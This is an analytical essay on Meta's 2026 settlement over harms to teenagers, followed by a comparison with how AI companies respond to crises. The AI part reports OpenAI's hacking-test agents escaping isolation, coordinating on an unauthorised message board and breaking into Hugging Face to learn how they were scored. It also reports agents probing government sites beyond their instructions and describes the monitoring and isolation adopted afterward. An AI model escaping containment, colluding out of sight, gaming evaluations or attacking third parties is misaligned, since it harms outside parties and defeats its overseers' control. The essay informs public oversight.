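The Journal's articles prompted a coalition of state attorneys general to investigate. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general brought cases in their own states. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists the federal suit's three main claims: that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, had used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

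Meta had already lost in other courts by the time the case reached a jury. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one person who sued Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. In August, according to the privacy group EPIC, a New Mexico case ended in a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much these defeats influenced the settlement, but they showed that Meta could lose on this kind of evidence.

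The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August. The states sought roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert. Meta had put the theoretical maximum at $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. On 25 August the states showed Francesco Fogu, an Instagram design director, a 2023 presentation he had co-written on regulation. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), one slide contained the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he did not remember writing it.

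Meta settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg had testified, and admitted no wrongdoing. James Steyer, who runs the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to pending legislation in California and the evidence emerging at trial. "Mark Zuckerberg saw the hammer coming down," he said in a statement quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

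Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement on 26 August and entered it as a consent judgment the same day, which made its terms enforceable in court. Press releases that call the settlement "proposed" predate her approval.

### What the settlement requires

The main terms cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram:

| Feature | Setting for teenagers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
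| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | A parent |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| School-day notifications | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | A parent |
| Like counts | Hidden | A parent |
| Personalised feed | On, with a non-personalised feed available | The teenager, or a parent who makes the alternative the rule |
| Autoplay | On, with the option to turn it off | The teenager, or a parent who turns it off |
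| Cosmetic surgery filters | Blocked | The announcements mention no exception |

Direct messages are exempt from the limits on daily and night use. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use and find accounts whose owners have lied about their age. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The court can punish Meta for misleading claims about its safety features. An independent auditor will check whether the measures exist and work, and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

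The Alabama Attorney General (2026) called the time limit a "hard cap", but any parent can lift it. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the controls, and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor them. Many parents will probably do nothing, since fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, according to the Washington Post. If parents do nothing, the time limit will stay in place, which helps the states, but the feed will also keep its engagement-based ranking unless somebody turns it off, which helps Meta.

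Meta must keep most of the terms for ten years, but the states' announcements guarantee the two-hour time limit for only five. If rival platforms adopt comparable terms, the limit will fall to one hour and last ten years. The Daily Journal described the tighter limit as automatic after five years, but the attorneys general say it depends on rivals adopting those terms.

### How much it costs Meta

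News reports put the settlement at between $16.7 billion and $18 billion. Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026), a reprint of the District of Columbia attorney general's announcement, divides $17.1 billion into $12.1 billion that Meta must pay and $5 billion that depends on its rivals. Meta's own figure is about $18 billion, made up of $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion. The difference comes mainly from Texas's separate agreement, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) describes the whole $17.1 billion as guaranteed, which contradicts the other accounts. It also reports that the deal resolves state claims over Cambridge Analytica, eight years after that scandal.

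Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. The full $17.1 billion settlement equals about 31 days of revenue, and the guaranteed $12.1 billion equals 22 days. Because Meta will pay over ten years, the annual cost is about 0.85% of its 2025 revenue for the full amount, or 0.6% for the guaranteed amount. The FTC's 2019 fine came to about 26 days of revenue by the same measure, so the largest state settlement with a technology company may cost Meta less, relative to its size, than that fine did.

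Meta's accounts will show a sharper effect in the short term. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta (2026) had forecast revenue of $61 billion to $64 billion for that quarter.

The restrictions on use could also cost Meta money, because the daily limit, night block, muted notifications and pauses all reduce the time teenagers spend seeing ads. Hidden like counts and blocked filters might reduce it indirectly. But a 2023 Gallup survey found that American teenagers spent an average of about 54 minutes a day on Instagram, so a two-hour limit mostly affects the heaviest users, who were the states' main concern. A one-hour limit would affect many more teenagers.

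Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from Americans aged 13 to 17, between 3% and 4% of Meta's total revenue. They used public surveys and market data because Meta does not publish the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, losing a quarter of that income would cost Meta less than 1% of its revenue. The larger risk for Meta is that teenagers who stop using Instagram will not return as adults.

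None of the terms that Meta and the states announced restricts advertising. Meta had already narrowed ad targeting for teenagers in 2021 and 2023, leaving advertisers only age and location. That was a real change to how Meta earned money from teenagers, but most of it came before Haugen went public. Meta still targets ads to adults with the same personal data and ranking system. The safeguards also apply only in the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported.

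### The clause on rivals

Meta will owe the last 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok accept a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each make a matching payment. Half of that 30% depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Meta is publicly urging both companies to join, even though it would then pay billions more and its own teenage users would get half as much time.

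Meta's explanation is that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, and it complicates the critics' argument. If one company limits use and its competitors do not, it loses users and advertising revenue to them. Even managers who wanted to change the business model would then have a reason to wait, and a rule covering the whole industry would cost each company less than a promise it made alone. Competition is a poor excuse for the weight Facebook gave the angry-face emoji, however, because removing that weight did not reduce activity on Facebook.

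It is also possible that Meta does not expect its rivals to agree, in which case it loses nothing by appealing to them and the clause effectively reduces what it pays. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the contingent payments would ever come due, because YouTube and TikTok were not parties to the case. The lawyers answered that states were already suing those companies or considering laws that would impose similar terms. The clause gives the states a further incentive of about $5 billion to get those terms imposed.

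Imposing the same restrictions on Meta's rivals may be difficult. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers think the restrictions would have violated the First Amendment if a law or a court had imposed them. Meta agreed to them, so no court had to decide whether they were constitutional. A rival that refuses to settle could raise that defence.

### Transformative, or a payoff?

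The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises "massive transformations" within months. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said, "Kids are not a business model." Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement*, 2026). Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that the settlement was "not perfect" but included many of the protections her group had sought.

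Uthmeier has a point about the money, which Meta can pay with about a month's revenue. He is less persuasive on the restrictions. Between 2021 and 2024, Meta offered teenagers reminders that they could ignore. It now has to lock them out after two hours unless a parent intervenes. That limits how much of American teenagers' attention Meta can sell, which is a structural change to one small part of its business. Rayfield's statement goes too far, though, because during those two hours Meta may still show teenagers ads and rank what they see by engagement.

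The path to the settlement is also evidence that a scandal can have consequences after the press moves on. Press attention to Haugen had largely passed by 2023, but the attorneys general had opened an investigation, obtained more internal documents through the courts and put Meta's executives in front of a jury. Meta's voluntary measures had set a binding limit on a teenager's daily use only if a parent chose one.

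## Do AI companies respond to crises in the same way?

A *frontier AI company* builds the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies sell subscriptions to individuals and access to businesses, and OpenAI now also sells advertisements in ChatGPT. By spring 2026 OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users but only 50 million subscribers, and businesses supplied 40% of its revenue, according to *Policy Blueprint Prepares Society for AI Disruption*, an online summary of AI news. OpenAI's sales do not cover its costs. Investors make up the difference, expecting its next models to be more capable and earn more, and much of their money pays for the computing power to build those models.

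OpenAI's business model therefore depends on rapid progress as Facebook's depends on attention. A structural change at such a company would mean slower development, release conditions that someone else enforces, or outsiders with the power to overrule its managers. Pauses are harder to classify. An AI company that halts training for a repair and then resumes at its old speed has made an expensive but narrow fix, just as a car factory that stops the line to repair a fault has not changed its business.

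### Young people and chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It promised parental controls a week later and launched them on 29 September.

A parent who links accounts with a teenager can block ChatGPT at certain hours and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI alerts the parent if it detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. But the teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent.

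That September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's steps and by a conversation with Altman, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. But in June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI had estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to review.

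OpenAI's parental controls fit the prediction well. The company built them quickly, under legal pressure, and they are a narrow fix that helps only families who switch them on. They resemble the optional tools that Instagram offered before the states sued Meta.

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, went further. The families of several teenagers sued the company. The first suit over a death came in October 2024 from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. On 29 October 2025, a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. This was a structural change for those users, because open-ended chat was its main product. It affected a small part of the business, since fewer than 10% of users gave their age as under 18.

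Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost a year after the ban, but the timing does not show that the ban caused it. By the company's own count, the ban had shut out only a small share of its users, and the company also had lawsuits to pay for. In January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families. Executives at other companies may still guess that the ban caused the bankruptcy and decide not to give up their own young users.

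### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended to keep them inside an isolated system, but they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They had identified it as a possible source of the test answers.

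The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and told the police (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly did not know that its own models were involved until it saw that post (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). It confirmed their involvement on 21 July.

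OpenAI presented the news as a partnership with Hugging Face to deal with a security incident. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had tested dangerous models recklessly and without watching them closely. Some people online went further and dismissed the incident as marketing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls that idea ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and had not noticed for days, and the models had hacked one of its partners. This doesn't refute Hutchins's complaint, since a company can suffer a real failure and still describe it in flattering terms.

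*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, both asked for a much fuller account of the attack. OpenAI added details on 28 July, sent two staff members to describe the attack at a security conference on 5 August, and later published the technical report it had promised. Facebook did worse in this respect, because it didn't tell its users about Cambridge Analytica for more than two years.

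OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said that the models were seeking the test's answers, but the investigators thought that most were trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

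This was more than publicity, because the investigators reached a different conclusion from the company's. But OpenAI had invited them. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, but no company has to agree to that.

### What OpenAI repaired, and what it slowed

Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which its models could use tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all such work on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet.

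These measures are narrow, because they address the fault that the attack exposed, and they are expensive. According to experts cited in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), the investigation alone used computing power worth between $4 million and $15 million. That is small beside the $14 billion loss OpenAI had projected, but the lost research time probably cost far more.

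The pauses are the best evidence against the prediction. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. It then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

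The slowdown did not last long. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 38 days after its first statement about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It cited a new test, modelled on the July incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. That result suggests the repair worked, at least under test conditions. But OpenAI had written the rules, decided when Astra reached the Critical level, and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. The rules committed it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in August it paused only part of the work.

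In late September, OpenAI paused training again after reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" in future too. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed, this time with internet access barred.

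OpenAI paused twice in three months, which is hard to dismiss as public relations. Facebook, by contrast, did not stop its ranking system while it looked into Myanmar. But each time, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to start again, and it went on to release Astra. The only model it shelved was an internal prototype that it had never meant to sell and that had mainly driven the attack.

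### Who can overrule OpenAI?

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He has warned that AI could cause an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not reducing that risk to an acceptable level. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which makes the final decision on releasing new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

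OpenAI had owed California a new board seat since before the crisis, so giving the seat to a critic with a vote on releases is weaker evidence of structural change than it looks. In October 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, OpenAI had agreed to add a director within a year who sat only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment by critics of the restructuring, points out that Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The crisis may have influenced whom the Foundation chose. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano is an observer without a vote at the company itself.

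The strongest outside pressure came from California Attorney General Bonta. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing models without proper oversight. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that put growth first (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI's response to the Raine case had encouraged Bonta.

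Two weeks after the lawsuit, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards for each step past a limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits, if adopted and enforced, would slow the advances in AI that investors are paying for. So far this is only a proposal, and it depends on rivals joining. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman has also been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

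The table sorts the main steps. "Public relations" here means anything a company tells or shows the public to restore trust, whether or not it is candid.

| Date (2026) | Step | Kind | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | First statement on the attack | Public relations | Done |
| July to August | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring | Narrow fix | In force |
| July to August | First training pause | Narrow fix | Over |
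| 26 August | METR's investigation | Public relations, with independent findings | Done |
| 9 September | Christiano's appointment | Structural change, owed since 2025 | Done |
| September to October | Second training pause | Narrow fix | Over |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Outside pressure that could force structural change | Pending |
| 30 November | Limits on capability | Structural change | Proposed |

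### How far the comparison with Facebook holds

Facebook kept its research on teenagers private until Haugen leaked it, whereas AI companies publicize many of the dangers of their own products. OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as "potentially catastrophic". After the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three similar cases. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Executives who warn of these dangers in public will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about them.

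But a warning takes little effort, and it can also advertise a powerful product. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the phrase "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. The Decoder noted that OpenAI called for a way to slow frontier development in the same post that set out its plan to build an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, adds that OpenAI broke up four safety teams in about two years, the last of them shortly before the attack.

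Some AI companies also have unusual legal structures. A charity controls OpenAI, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, while at Meta Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. The charity's control of OpenAI matters less than it might, because nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and have to protect both the charity's mission and the investors' returns. The board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Investors will have more influence once OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it is preparing to do. That could favour safety, since another rogue agent would hurt the share price, but investors also want the company to release its next model.

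A third difference is that AI companies depend less on holding people's attention. Businesses that pay for a model to write software don't want a chatbot that keeps their staff talking. Hitzig fears that advertising will recreate Facebook's incentive to hold attention at OpenAI, and Google can already pay for DeepMind's work out of advertising profits. Even without ads, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival. Meta made the same argument about time limits for teenagers. In one respect, AI companies may be in a harder position than Facebook was in 2018. Facebook could cut off outside apps and keep selling advertisements as before. The danger at OpenAI came from building and testing very capable models, which OpenAI cannot stop doing without giving up its business.

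The US government has also intervened more directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the government's approach as a licensing system in practice. Platformer reported that the administration had also made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. As a result, when Hugging Face was attacked, it found that Anthropic's models refused much of the defensive work, and it turned to a Chinese model.

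No American regulator ever took Facebook's main service offline, so Facebook is a poor guide on this point. It is less clear that the government will use its power to slow AI development. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules and has backed four California bills, including one to protect young people. Until such rules pass, most of OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary.

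James Steyer of Common Sense Media expects public anger to reach AI companies too. "Meta's settlement is a warning for the AI industry," he told Axios, in *Big Tech faces Big Resistance*. Axios adds that AI companies have a weakness Facebook lacked, because they need huge data centres that local people can block. In an Annenberg survey, 61% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area. Local opposition helped block or delay at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

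The warning has limits, since Meta can easily afford its settlement. But legal action has come sooner this time. The states sued Meta two years after Haugen's documents appeared, while California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.
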